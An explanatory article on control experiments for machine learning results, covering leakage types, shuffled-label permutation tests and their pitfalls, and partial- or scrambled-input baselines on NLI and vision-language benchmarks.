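# Automated sanity checks and control experiments for machine learning results

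## What a control experiment can show about a machine learning result

In machine learning, researchers fit a computer program, called a model, to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Most results are scores, such as the share of scans a model labels correctly or how many more mathematics problems it solves than its predecessor. A score can mislead even when the code ran without errors and the paper reports it correctly. A control experiment is an extra run whose outcome researchers can predict by assuming the main result is sound. If the outcome differs from the prediction, either the result is wrong or someone has misunderstood how it came about.

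Researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They train the model on the training data, use the validation data to choose between versions of the model (for instance, how large to make it or when to stop training), and hold back the test data until the end. The score on the test data is an estimate of how the model would perform on new cases. This estimate is reliable only if the test data had no influence on training or on the choice between versions, and only if the test cases resemble the ones the claim is about. The first condition is harder to guarantee for large language models, because they learn from huge amounts of web text that may well include a public test.

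### Negative and positive controls

Biologists use controls routinely, and one of their examples applies well to machine learning. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a search for compounds that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, a protective layer that makes them more resistant to antibiotics. The researchers put candidate compounds into wells on a plate. Some wells get no compound and should show 0% inhibition, while others get an antibiotic known to work and should show 100%.

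The well without a compound is a negative control, a run without the claimed cause, in which the effect should vanish. If no biofilm grows there, something else on the plate is suppressing it, so a candidate's apparent success is weak evidence that it works. The well with the antibiotic is a positive control, a run with a planted effect that the method should find. If biofilm grows there, the set-up cannot detect inhibition, and a candidate's failure is also weak evidence. Hunter and colleagues recommend running controls in a pilot, because controls can expose a flaw but cannot repair the experiment afterwards.

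Some control experiments in machine learning take a few lines of code. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2019) suggests setting every input to zero and training anyway. The model should do worse than it does with real inputs. If it doesn't, it wasn't extracting useful information from them. His positive control is to train on a handful of examples, as few as two, and check that the model can fit them perfectly, because a model that can't has a bug.

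Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a popular way of training language models to reason. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the improvement comes from the information in the marks by giving out rewards at random. If it did, random rewards should have produced no gain. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 percentage points with correct rewards and 21.4 with random ones, almost three quarters as much. When no answer was rewarded, training had nothing to act on and the model did not change. Random rewards mostly brought no gain on models from the Llama and OLMo families.

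A failed negative control shows that an explanation is wrong or incomplete, but it doesn't supply a better one. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen's original training data had included MATH-500. They gave the model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Both models scored 0.0% on the same completion task with a newer benchmark. When they trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic problems, its performance improved steadily only with correct rewards.

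The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, instead offers the training algorithm as the explanation. The algorithm's clipping rule, which limits the size of updates, can amplify habits the model already had, even when the rewards carry no information. The two explanations may not conflict, since reciting a memorised solution is also a habit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) treats the question as open and includes the model's prior strength in mathematics as a third possible explanation.

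Few papers test every claimed gain with a control. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted in a Self-Driving Microfluidics Laboratory?* (2026) does so in a study of whether a learned model can choose the next measurement in an automated laboratory. Shuffling the labels removes the information a model could use to locate the target, so no strategy should beat the reference. On shuffled labels, the reference needed 4.11 measurements and the model-guided strategies needed between 3.89 and 4.36. The paper classified any gain that also appeared under shuffling as an artefact, and strategies that were deliberately given the labels as positive controls.

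### Six kinds of error, and a seventh

*Leakage* occurs when a model's training or selection uses information that would not be available in real use, which inflates the test score. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* (AI Snake Oil) compares it to giving away the answers before an exam, and mentions an oncology paper in *Nature* that had over 600 citations before anyone found the leak. The standard taxonomy, from *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023), distinguishes eight types.

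| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not cleanly separate | No test set | Researchers score the model on the data it learned from |
| | Joint pre-processing | Researchers multiply rare cases before the split, so copies land on both sides |
| | Joint feature selection | Researchers use the test cases when picking the most predictive inputs |
| | Duplicates | The same item occurs in training and test data |
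| Illegitimate features | Proxy for the answer | A model predicts high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs |
| Test data unlike the cases the claim is about | Temporal leakage | The test data include dates before the training data |
| | Dependence | Tissue images from one patient fall on both sides |
| | Sampling bias | The test omits borderline cases of autism, which are the hardest to diagnose |

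Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 fields that had found such errors, affecting 294 papers in all. By May 2024, the running list at Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. The share of papers with pitfalls varies widely. It was 156 of 171 in a review of legal prediction and 16 of 62 in one of radiology. These counts don't give an error rate for machine learning as a whole, because a field enters the list only after someone has found errors in it. Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers but not the code.

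Leakage can change a study's conclusions. Of 12 papers on predicting civil war that shared their code and data, four claimed that complex models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. They were also the only ones with leakage. Correcting it eliminated the complex models' advantage in three of the papers. In the fourth, the difference in scores shrank from 0.14 to 0.01, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

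*Reliance on a shortcut* means that the model uses a cue that predicts the answer in this dataset but is not what the claim is about. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums by tapping its hoof but was reading its questioner's body language. A modern case is a pneumonia detector that works on X-rays from one hospital and fails on those from another, because the hospitals produce their images slightly differently. Kapoor and Narayanan classify this case as sampling bias, a form of leakage, so the two categories overlap. The practical difference is that a shortcut can persist even when the training and test data are properly separated, because the cue is present in both.

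A good result can also come from *chance and selective reporting*. One of the civil war papers reported a score of 0.85, but its test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war, and Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95. Nine of the 12 papers gave no significance test or measure of uncertainty for their comparisons. Selective reporting makes a chance result more likely. If an analysis has a 2% chance of looking convincing when there is nothing to find, someone who tries 20 independent variants and reports the best has a 33% chance of getting a convincing result (1 − 0.98²⁰, by the formula that Kamitani and Shirakawa use). With about 35 variants, the chance is one half.

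In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two AI agents data from the same American health survey and opposite goals, and told both to use defensible methods. One agent found that people with more vitamin D had slightly fewer depressive symptoms (p = 0.0006), while the other found no association (p = 0.855).

A *weak baseline* makes a new method look better than it is. The baseline is the older or simpler method that the new one has to beat, and researchers have an incentive to tune their own method harder. Sometimes the baseline is the same model before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what that model achieves with better prompting, which requires no further training. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat format considerably lowers the starting scores of its base models. For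 Qwen2.5-Math-7B, much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model up to what it could already do without that format.

*Credit given to the wrong component* means that the improvement is real but the paper's explanation for it is wrong. Shao and colleagues re-ran two published methods that train on very weak signals, one of which uses only a single example. Both methods improved Qwen models but often did nothing for other model families. A reader who had seen only the Qwen results would have credited the new signal with an improvement that apparently came from the model.

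The last of the six is a *bug in the code*. Karpathy observes that neural network training "fails silently", meaning that a misconfigured network usually still trains but works a bit worse. A programmer might mirror the images but forget to mirror the labels, or limit the loss when they meant to limit the gradients. An off-by-one error can feed a model the item it is supposed to predict, which makes the bug a leak as well and raises the score instead of lowering it.

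Fabricated numbers are a seventh problem, and controls may not catch them, because someone who invents the main score can also invent a control score that supports it. Detecting fabrication requires the original logs or a new run by someone else.

### What a pass is worth

Two rates determine how much a control can show. The detection rate is the share of flawed results that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound results that it flags. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 results, 300 are flawed. A control with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would flag 240 of the flawed results and miss 60. It would pass 665 of the 700 sound results. Of the 725 results that pass, 60 are flawed, so passing the control lowers the chance that a result is flawed from 30% to about 8%.

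If the control detects 10% of flawed results, 270 of them pass along with the same 665 sound ones, so a result that passes has a 29% chance of being flawed. A truthful report that a result passed this control therefore gives readers almost no information about whether it is flawed.

The detection rate also depends on the type of error. A control that detects leakage well may be unable to detect a weak baseline. If it flags results with a weak baseline no more often than sound results, a pass doesn't change the odds that the baseline is weak. The statement that a result "passed its controls" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which controls were run and which errors they can detect.

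If a result passes two independent controls with the rates of 80% and 5%, the chance of a flaw would fall below 2%. Controls that share a blind spot are not independent, so passing both is weaker evidence. For example, if both use the same contaminated test set, the second pass adds little. *Negative controls* (2023), a paper on methods for observational studies, describes two other complications. Biases in opposite directions can cancel and produce a null result that looks clean, and a control can fail because of a bias that does not affect the main result. A failed control is a reason to investigate, and in the example with a 10% detection rate, fewer than half of the flagged results would be flawed.

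Kamitani and Shirakawa apply the same reasoning to the original finding. They judge a convincing result by how much more often it appears when the claim is true than when it is false. Their example, with illustrative figures, is software that reconstructs what a person saw from recordings of brain activity. If genuine reconstructions look realistic 95% of the time and spurious ones 90%, the ratio is only 1.06, so realism is nearly worthless as evidence. If the test is to pick the true image out of 100, and genuine reconstructions succeed 90% of the time and spurious ones 1%, the ratio is 90. In real work, people tend to guess the rate for false claims. A negative control can measure it, provided that the control repeats the whole analysis, including any selection.

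### Running controls by script

Checking results has become more pressing with research agents, which are language model systems that plan, code, run and write up experiments with little human help. Fa and Culjak argue that agents produce plausible analyses faster than anyone can verify them. The material needed for verification is often missing too. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues examined 24 runnable research systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) and found that code was available for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38%.

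Automating analysis also makes controls easier to run. Fa and Culjak likewise argue that an agent that can produce a finding with almost no effort can try to refute it just as easily, which leaves less excuse for not trying. A script can shuffle labels, blank out inputs, repeat a run with new random numbers or search for duplicates, as readily at the end of a long project as at the start. Controls that require retraining a large model still take a lot of computing time. Some questions are also hard to script. Whether a blood-pressure drug is a fair input for predicting high blood pressure depends on when the doctor would use the prediction, and Kapoor and Narayanan leave that judgement to people who know the field.

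## Shuffled-label tests for leakage

A shuffled-label test is a negative control. The researcher reassigns the labels at random, so that the inputs carry no information about them, and reruns the whole analysis. A sound analysis should now score at chance. If it scores clearly higher, information about the test labels is reaching the model by an unintended route.

### The procedure and its p-value

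A single shuffled run can score well or badly by luck, so the test uses many.

1. Run the complete analysis on the real data and record the test score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the cases and leave the inputs as they are.
3. Run the complete analysis again, including every step that reads a label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled scores. Their spread is the null distribution.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as good as the real one, and compute p = (1 + count) / (B + 1).

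The added 1 counts the real run. If the inputs carry no information about the labels, the real labelling is one more random arrangement, so its score is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 scores. The lowest possible p is therefore 1/(B + 1), however good the real score is. With 100 shuffles, that is 1/101, or about 0.0099. A p of 0.001 requires at least 999 shuffles.

This limit is visible in Zare (2026), *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*. The foundation models are large networks trained on many EEGs, which are scalp recordings of the brain's electrical activity, before being used for diagnosis. Scores are AUROCs, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect model). Zare ran six shuffled-label tests with 100 shuffles each, and four of them gave p = 0.0099, although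 their real scores ranged from 0.793 to 0.860. The equal p-values mean only that no shuffled run did as well as the real one. In another test, on telling Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia, the real score was 0.670 and nine of the 100 shuffled runs scored at least as high, giving p = 0.099. The shuffled scores averaged 0.517, but with only 59 patients their standard deviation was 0.106, so luck could easily produce 0.670.

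An average shuffled score well above chance points to leakage. A small p-value means that the real score is higher than the same analysis usually gets from shuffled labels, but the model can still perform poorly. Arias, Arratia and Duarte-López (2017), in *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests*, ran eight types of classifier on 65 datasets. In 7.8% of the 2,331 runs, p was below 0.05 even though the F-score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was below 0.5. A small p-value doesn't rule out leakage either, since leaked information can raise the real score too.

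The standard reference, *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* by Ojala and Garriga (2010), describes both the label shuffle and a second test, which shuffles each feature separately within each class. Among the patients with a disease, for example, the second test reassigns each measurement separately, so that one patient's temperature ends up next to another's blood pressure, and it does the same among the healthy people. Each measurement keeps its relation to the disease, but the combinations within a person are lost. If the classifier does just as well on such data, it wasn't using the combinations, and a simpler model that treats the measurements one by one might be enough. Suppose two sensors always agree when a machine is healthy and always disagree when it is faulty, and each reads high half the time in both states. A classifier that compares the sensors is always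 right on the real data and drops to chance after the within-class shuffle. This test helps explain how a classifier works, but the label shuffle is the one to use for detecting leakage.

### Where in the pipeline to shuffle

Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman give the classic example in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009). A dataset has 50 samples in two equal classes and 5,000 predictors, all random numbers unrelated to the class, so no classifier can do better than guessing on new data. An analyst picks the 100 predictors that correlate best with the labels across all 50 samples, then estimates a classifier's error rate by cross-validation. This method splits the samples into parts, called folds, and tests on each fold in turn after training on the rest. The estimated error rate averages 3%, while the true rate is 50%.

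The selection wrongly used all 50 labels, including those that cross-validation later held back. Out of 5,000 random predictors, the best 100 will have a correlation of about 0.3 or more with the labels by chance. This correlation extends to the held-back samples because their labels were used to choose the predictors.

If the analyst shuffles the labels before the selection step, that step searches all 5,000 columns again and picks a different 100 that happen to fit the new labels. The error rate is again about 3%. Because the shuffled labels are meaningless, this near-perfect accuracy must come from a flaw in the analysis. The p-value is also large, because the real run did no better than the shuffled ones.

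If the analyst shuffles after the selection step, the test gives the opposite answer and supports a result that is pure noise. The 100 columns still fit the real labels but have no relation to the shuffled ones. The real run is therefore right 97% of the time, compared with about half the time for the shuffled runs, and p takes its lowest possible value.

Ready-made functions make this mistake easy to make. *Test with permutations the significance of a classification score*, by Gramfort, demonstrates one from scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. The user passes in a classifier and a table of data, and the function shuffles the labels and recomputes the score. It repeats only the steps inside that classifier, so if the user selected columns beforehand, the selection is not repeated for each shuffle. The user can fix this by combining the selection and the classifier into one object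 and passing that in instead.

Choosing between models is also a form of selection. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, Alve (2026) simulated studies of 40 people with no real effect, in which the analysis picked the best of eight candidate models. Shuffling labels for the winning model alone gave a false positive in 24% of the simulated studies, at a threshold meant to allow 5%. Repeating the choice of model in every shuffle reduced this to 4%. Those rates are six and one out of 25 studies, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. The winning model's score is the best of eight, so it needs to be compared with shuffled scores that are also the best of eight. Repeating the choice raised the cutoff for the top 5% of shuffled scores from 0.667 to 0.719.

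Alve also tried this on real wrist-movement recordings from 55 people, 23 of whom had depression. Repeating model selection raised the mean of the null distribution by 0.044. That figure comes from only 23 shuffles, and it doesn't match the means in the same table, 0.502 and 0.564, which differ by 0.062. Alve also leaves open whether part of the rise is an artefact of pooling scores from different kinds of model. The rise didn't change the conclusion, because the real score of 0.928 beat every shuffled run in both versions, giving a p-value of 1/24, or 0.042. The case for repeating the selection therefore rests on the simulation and the logic of the textbook example.

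A shuffled-label average below chance is also worth investigating, because the division into folds can depend on the labels. Each of Alve's folds had a similar mix of depressed and healthy people. An early version of the analysis kept these folds when shuffling the labels, and the shuffled scores averaged 0.471, below chance. After a shuffle, a fold could contain too many positive cases, which left too few in the training data and pushed the predictions the wrong way. Rebuilding the folds after each shuffle brought the average close to 0.5 (the paper gives both 0.490 and 0.499).

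A script that reruns the analysis on shuffled labels can't repeat choices that a person made by hand. If an analyst dropped a variable because the results looked better without it, every shuffled run omits it too. Alve recommends fixing the analysis in advance or testing it on people whose data weren't used to develop it.

### Which errors the test catches

The textbook example suggests a general rule. The test exposes a leak only if the rerun creates the leak again with the shuffled labels.

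| Flaw | Effect of shuffling | Score on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis selects predictors using test labels | The selection finds new predictors that fit the shuffled labels | Above chance |
| The analysis copies rare cases before the split | Each copy carries the same shuffled label as its original, so the model can recall it | Above chance |
| The analysis scales inputs using averages that include test data | The averages never involved labels | Chance |
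| A stored column encodes the real label | The column no longer matches the labels | Chance |
| The data contain near-duplicates as separate rows | The two rows usually get unrelated labels | Chance |
| The hospital predicts the label | The link between hospital and label disappears | Chance |

The test does not detect the last four flaws. The two rows marked "above chance" apply only if the selection and the copying happen after the shuffle. If someone copied the rare cases earlier and saved the file, the copies are ordinary duplicates and the test misses them.

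Stored columns are a serious gap because they can greatly inflate a score. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes a software package that combines a shuffled-label test with other leakage checks, and evaluates the test on 9,000 simulated datasets. Some had a planted leak, such as a column with each subject's average outcome or a noisy copy of the outcome. In these simulations, Korkmaz trained each model once and then shuffled the labels against its fixed predictions.

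This seemed to work well only when the predictors contained no real signal. In that case, datasets with the noisy copy always gave a small p, and those with the subject averages did so in 85% of cases with 100 samples and in all cases with 250 or more. Clean datasets gave a small p in 6% to 9% of cases, slightly more than the intended 5%. But analysts normally hope for a real signal, which also produces a small p. When one was present, 57% of the clean datasets with 100 samples gave a small p, as did all of those with 1,000. As Korkmaz points out, the fixed-prediction test detects a relationship between predictions and labels, whatever its cause. It therefore cannot be used to detect leakage when the model has learned a real signal.

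By default, the package refits the model for every shuffle, which Korkmaz states keeps false positives at the intended rate. The 9,000-dataset simulation didn't test this, because 200 refits per dataset would have raised the running time from about 75 minutes to over 100 hours. Refitting also wouldn't expose the planted columns, which were computed from the real labels before the shuffling, unless each rerun computed them again from the shuffled labels.

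Korkmaz's case study shows the same problem on real data. The task was to predict three-year survival in ovarian cancer from gene activity, using 2,015 samples from 14 studies. A careful analysis had an AUROC of 0.610, and one with three leaked columns and a looser split had 0.810. The shuffled-label test gave both p = 0.002, the lowest value possible with 500 shuffles. A scan of single columns also missed the leak, because the noisy copy of the outcome scored 0.54, below the alarm threshold of 0.9. A scan of all columns together separated the two analyses (p = 0.27 and p = 0.0099), but in simulations it also flagged clean data whenever there was real signal. The clearest evidence came from adding the leaked columns and changing nothing else, which raised the AUROC from 0.717 to 0.810, but an analyst must already suspect those columns to make that comparison.

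Confounds can pass a shuffled-label test for the same reason stored columns can. Zare trained classifiers on the outputs of five foundation models to tell which of two datasets an EEG recording came from. All five models reached an AUROC of 1.000, and their averages fell to between 0.488 and 0.506 when the dataset labels were shuffled. The test confirmed that the datasets differ, but the difference could lie in the equipment, the processing, the patients or their diagnoses. A study that took its patients from one hospital and its healthy controls from another could get a perfect score from differences between the hospitals and still pass the test.

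Confounds need separate checks. Five of the depressed people in Alve's wrist data were in hospital, so the model might have been detecting ward routine. Without the hospitalised participants, the AUROC was almost unchanged at 0.927, and a new set of shuffles gave p = 0.0089. This makes ward routine an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out confounds that nobody recorded.

The test also doesn't show where a model's ability comes from. One of Zare's foundation models, BIOT, passed it on the task of telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, with an AUROC of 0.836, but the same network with random weights scored 0.835. Zare's protocol therefore adds three other controls: stronger conventional methods, networks with random weights, and further training on scrambled labels. In the scrambled-label control, a model called REVE scored 0.8397 after further training on correct labels and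 0.8392 after training on scrambled ones. This suggests that the correct labels contributed nothing, but the comparison isn't conclusive because the two versions also differed in how long they could train. None of the six diagnostic tasks met all of Zare's conditions for crediting a foundation model with an advantage.

### When one person supplies many rows

Health studies often have many rows of data from few people. In a smartphone study that Alve reanalysed, 38 students supplied 1,938 week-long windows of data, and each window had the label of the student it came from. If each person has a single label, the shuffle has to give all of that person's rows the same new label.

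Shuffling labels row by row would treat the 1,938 windows as independent, when they come from only 38 students, and would make the null distribution too narrow. It can also hide a leak. If the split puts some of a student's windows in the training data and others in the test data, the model can learn to identify the student and predict that student's training label. This still works if all the student's windows share a new label after the shuffle, so the shuffled score stays above chance. But if every window gets its own random label, identifying the student doesn't help, and the score drops to chance as it would with a sound split. Chaibub Neto and colleagues (2019) used this effect to measure how much a medical classifier relies on identifying people.

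Alve simulated studies with 20 to 80 participants and no real effect to measure how much the unit matters. A standard significance test that counted windows as independent detected an effect in 70% to 80% of them, and adding participants didn't lower that rate. Shuffling whole participants gave false positives in 10% of studies with 20 participants and about 3% of larger ones. With 40 to 60 simulated studies per setting, those rates are compatible with the intended 5%. However, shuffling whole participants often misses real effects in small studies. With 20 participants, the test detected the largest planted effect only a quarter of the time.

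In the smartphone study, the AUROC with real labels was 0.636. Nine of the 57 runs with shuffled labels matched or beat it, so p was 10/58, or 0.17. The model identified one of the seven students with depression, but a reader who compared 0.636 only with 0.5 might have thought it worked.

Sometimes the label varies within a person. In Zare's seizure data, each of the 23 patients supplied four-second segments with and without a seizure, so Zare shuffled the labels within each patient. The shuffled scores had a standard deviation of only 0.010, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 in the tests that shuffled one diagnosis per person. The 0.010 is probably an underestimate, because neighbouring segments of a seizure resemble each other, but the real score of 0.793 was so far above the shuffled average of 0.502 that this hardly matters.

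### Training accuracy and test accuracy on random labels

A network can score perfectly on shuffled labels without any leak if it is scored on its training data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues demonstrated this in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017) by giving random labels to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Standard networks still learned to reproduce these labels almost without error, which they could only do by memorising them. Their accuracy on the test images was about 10%, the rate expected from guessing.

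Because a model can memorise shuffled labels, its training accuracy on them can be high whether or not the analysis is flawed. Test accuracy is more informative, since memorised answers don't help with new images whose labels are unrelated to their content. If test accuracy rises well above chance, some of the test answers must have reached the model. Memorisation is also a concern with probes, which have their own random-label controls.

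Memorisation even helps to expose test rows that the analysis has copied into the training data. A network that has memorised these rows' shuffled labels will repeat them in the test, which raises the score, but only if each row has the same shuffled label in both places. *PRAISE* (Achterweust, Groot Nibbelink and colleagues, 2026), a guide to published models for scientists who don't program, recommends shuffling the training labels and retraining whenever a score looks too good. It treats a result well above chance as a possible sign of leakage or of an error in the procedure. As worded, this version leaves the test labels real, so a network that has memorised the shuffled label of a leaked row will usually get that row wrong, and the leak stays hidden. Shuffling only the training labels can still reveal other mistakes, such as using the test score to decide when to stop training. To catch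 leaked rows as well, the analyst has to shuffle all the labels before the split.

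## Scrambled and partial inputs

Researchers can also do the reverse of a shuffled-label test by keeping the labels and changing the inputs. If a paper claims that a model relies on word order, an image or a particular sentence, they can scramble or remove that part of the input and score the model again. The score should fall if the claim is right.

This control has three versions. Researchers can leave out part of the input, such as the image in a question about an image. They can scramble the input at test time, so that a model trained on normal text receives disordered text. Or they can scramble the training data to find out how much a model can learn without the structure that scrambling removes.

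### Leaving out the premise

The best-known example comes from natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Without the premise, a model should do little better than guessing. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a dataset of over half a million pairs, its accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a more varied successor, its accuracy was 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

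The clues came from the crowd workers who read each photo caption and wrote one entailed, one neutral and one contradictory hypothesis for it. To contradict the caption, they often used a word like "nobody" or described someone sleeping. For entailment, they replaced "dog" with "animal", as the example in their instructions did. Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer. Gururangan and colleagues then labelled test pairs as easy if their classifier got them right and hard if it didn't. The best of three published models scored 86.5% overall, but 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones.

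*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak et al., 2018) ran the same control on ten datasets. The hypothesis-only model beat always guessing the most common label on six of them and matched it on the other four. On one dataset it scored 86.6%, above the best published result for models given both sentences (80.6%). *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in datasets written by language models instead of crowd workers. Classifiers trained on one such dataset did much better on the others than on SNLI, so text from different models may contain the same patterns.

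A hypothesis-only model that fails is weaker evidence than one that succeeds. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that the pair gives the label. For example, A with B means entailment, A with F means contradiction, and A with D means neutral. Each code word occurs equally often with every label, so the codes don't help a model that sees only one sentence, but a model that sees both can score 100% without understanding either.

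Real data contain milder versions of this. On SNLI, Feng and colleagues raised a hypothesis-only model's accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6% by giving it the last noun of the premise as well. The gain equals 15% of the pairs the model had previously got wrong, though the extra word would rarely help a person. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the word was "camera", and children near cameras in the training data are usually smiling.

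A successful partial-input model shows that a clue exists, but not that other models use it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests separately whether language models use such clues when they judge where an AI agent's failed run went wrong. The test edits the record of the run to move a clue while leaving the error in place. If the model's answer changes, moving the clue must alone have caused the change.

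### Image questions without the image

Models that accept both images and text have made this control important again. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), from Microsoft Research, tested six leading models on medical benchmarks and found that they often chose the right answer with the image removed. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images or videos from six benchmarks without noting this in the prompts. Four frontier models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and often described images that were not in the input.

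These percentages include lucky guesses. The paper's counts for GPT-5.1 on three multiple-choice benchmarks let readers subtract the score expected from random guessing.

| Benchmark | With images | Without images | Guessing | Share of score kept | Share kept above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 76.0% | 47.9% | 25% | 63% | 45% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 20% | 67% | 52% |
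| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 20% | 71% | 57% |

GPT-5.1 therefore needed the images for only about half of its score above chance. Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images.

Researchers trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it outperformed all the frontier models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It could only have used patterns in the questions and answer options, so a high score on this benchmark is poor evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

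The paper's remedy is to delete every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. This removed 74% to 77% of the questions in the three benchmarks, but the figure overstates how many were flawed. If three models guess independently on a five-option test, at least one will be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), even if every question requires its image. The deletion also leaves questions that these particular models tend to get wrong. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating such scores as absolute.

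The wording of the prompt also affects scores. When GPT-5.1 was told that the image was missing and asked to guess, it scored lower on all three benchmarks than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. A control that tells the model the image is missing can therefore underestimate how well the model can do without it.

A large drop in accuracy can also be misleading. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the model LLaVA fell from 94% to 50% on yes/no questions when the image was removed. It had answered "no" to every question, and "no" was correct for half of them. The 50% score therefore reflects the model's default answer and doesn't show whether the questions contain clues. When only part of each image was blacked out, LLaVA scored 88% or 78%, depending on how much was covered.

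Benchmarks differ widely in how much they depend on their images. On the Vietnamese exam questions of *VMMU* (2025), commercial models averaged 51.5% without the visual material and Gemini-3-Pro reached 64.0%, compared with 25.9% for guessing. On the Korean questions of *KMMMU* (2026), removing the images lowered Gemini-3-Flash's score from 45.2% to 20.4%. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing them lowered the open models' scores by 34 to 61 percentage points on the easiest type of question.

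### Scrambling words at test time

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) scrambled the words in both the premise and the hypothesis. They trained models on normal MultiNLI data, then randomly reordered each test pair 100 times so that no word kept its position. RoBERTa-large labeled 90.6% of the pairs correctly in their normal order, and for 98.7% of the pairs it labeled at least one reordering correctly.

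The 98.7% is weak evidence about word order, because a program that picks one of three labels at random will almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts. The average is more informative. When RoBERTa labelled a pair correctly in the normal order, it also labelled 70.7% of the reorderings correctly on average. A model that ignored word order would have scored 100%, and one that guessed at random would have scored about 33%. Two human experts got 58% and 38% right on 200 scrambled pairs, but this comparison favours the model because the pairs were all ones that RoBERTa had labelled correctly when scrambled.

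A high score on scrambled text shows that the benchmark doesn't require word order, as long as the scrambling destroyed that order. It doesn't show that the model ignores word order, because the model might use it when it is available and rely on the words alone when it isn't.

Test items whose answers depend on word order are needed to tell whether a model ignores order or the benchmark doesn't require it. PAWS contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, and the model must decide whether each pair is a paraphrase. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested a smaller RoBERTa model after further training on each task. Scrambling the test sentences reduced its PAWS score from 94.5% to 62.2%, not far above the 56.6% scored by a network without the general training on text. RoBERTa can therefore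 use word order when a task requires it, so its tolerance of scrambling on MultiNLI is at least partly due to the benchmark.

### Falls caused by unfamiliar inputs

A fall in score is ambiguous as well. A model that learned from ordinary sentences has rarely seen anything like "postman the at barked dog the". It might fail because the order carried necessary information, or because the input is too unlike its training data. One way to separate these explanations is to train the model on scrambled text too, so that scrambled test sentences are no longer unfamiliar. The pre-training study by Sinha and colleagues includes the necessary runs. (QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.)

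| Text in task training | Text in test | MultiNLI | QNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 86.1% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| Normal | Scrambled | 68.1% | 81.1% | 62.2% |
| Scrambled | Scrambled | 80.0% | 87.5% | 65.2% |

On MultiNLI, scrambling the test set lowered the score by 18 points, and training on scrambled text recovered 12 of them. About two thirds of the drop was avoidable, then, and probably came from the model's unfamiliarity with scrambled text. On PAWS, the score dropped by 32 points and training on scrambled text recovered only 3, so nearly all of the drop came from the lost order.

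Another experiment shows that a model's behaviour on scrambled text can change greatly while its accuracy on normal text barely changes. In the test-time study, Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about scrambled pairs. The share of pairs with at least one reordering that the model labelled correctly fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on normal pairs stayed at about 91%. Someone who saw only the scrambled scores would have concluded that the models with and without this training read very differently.

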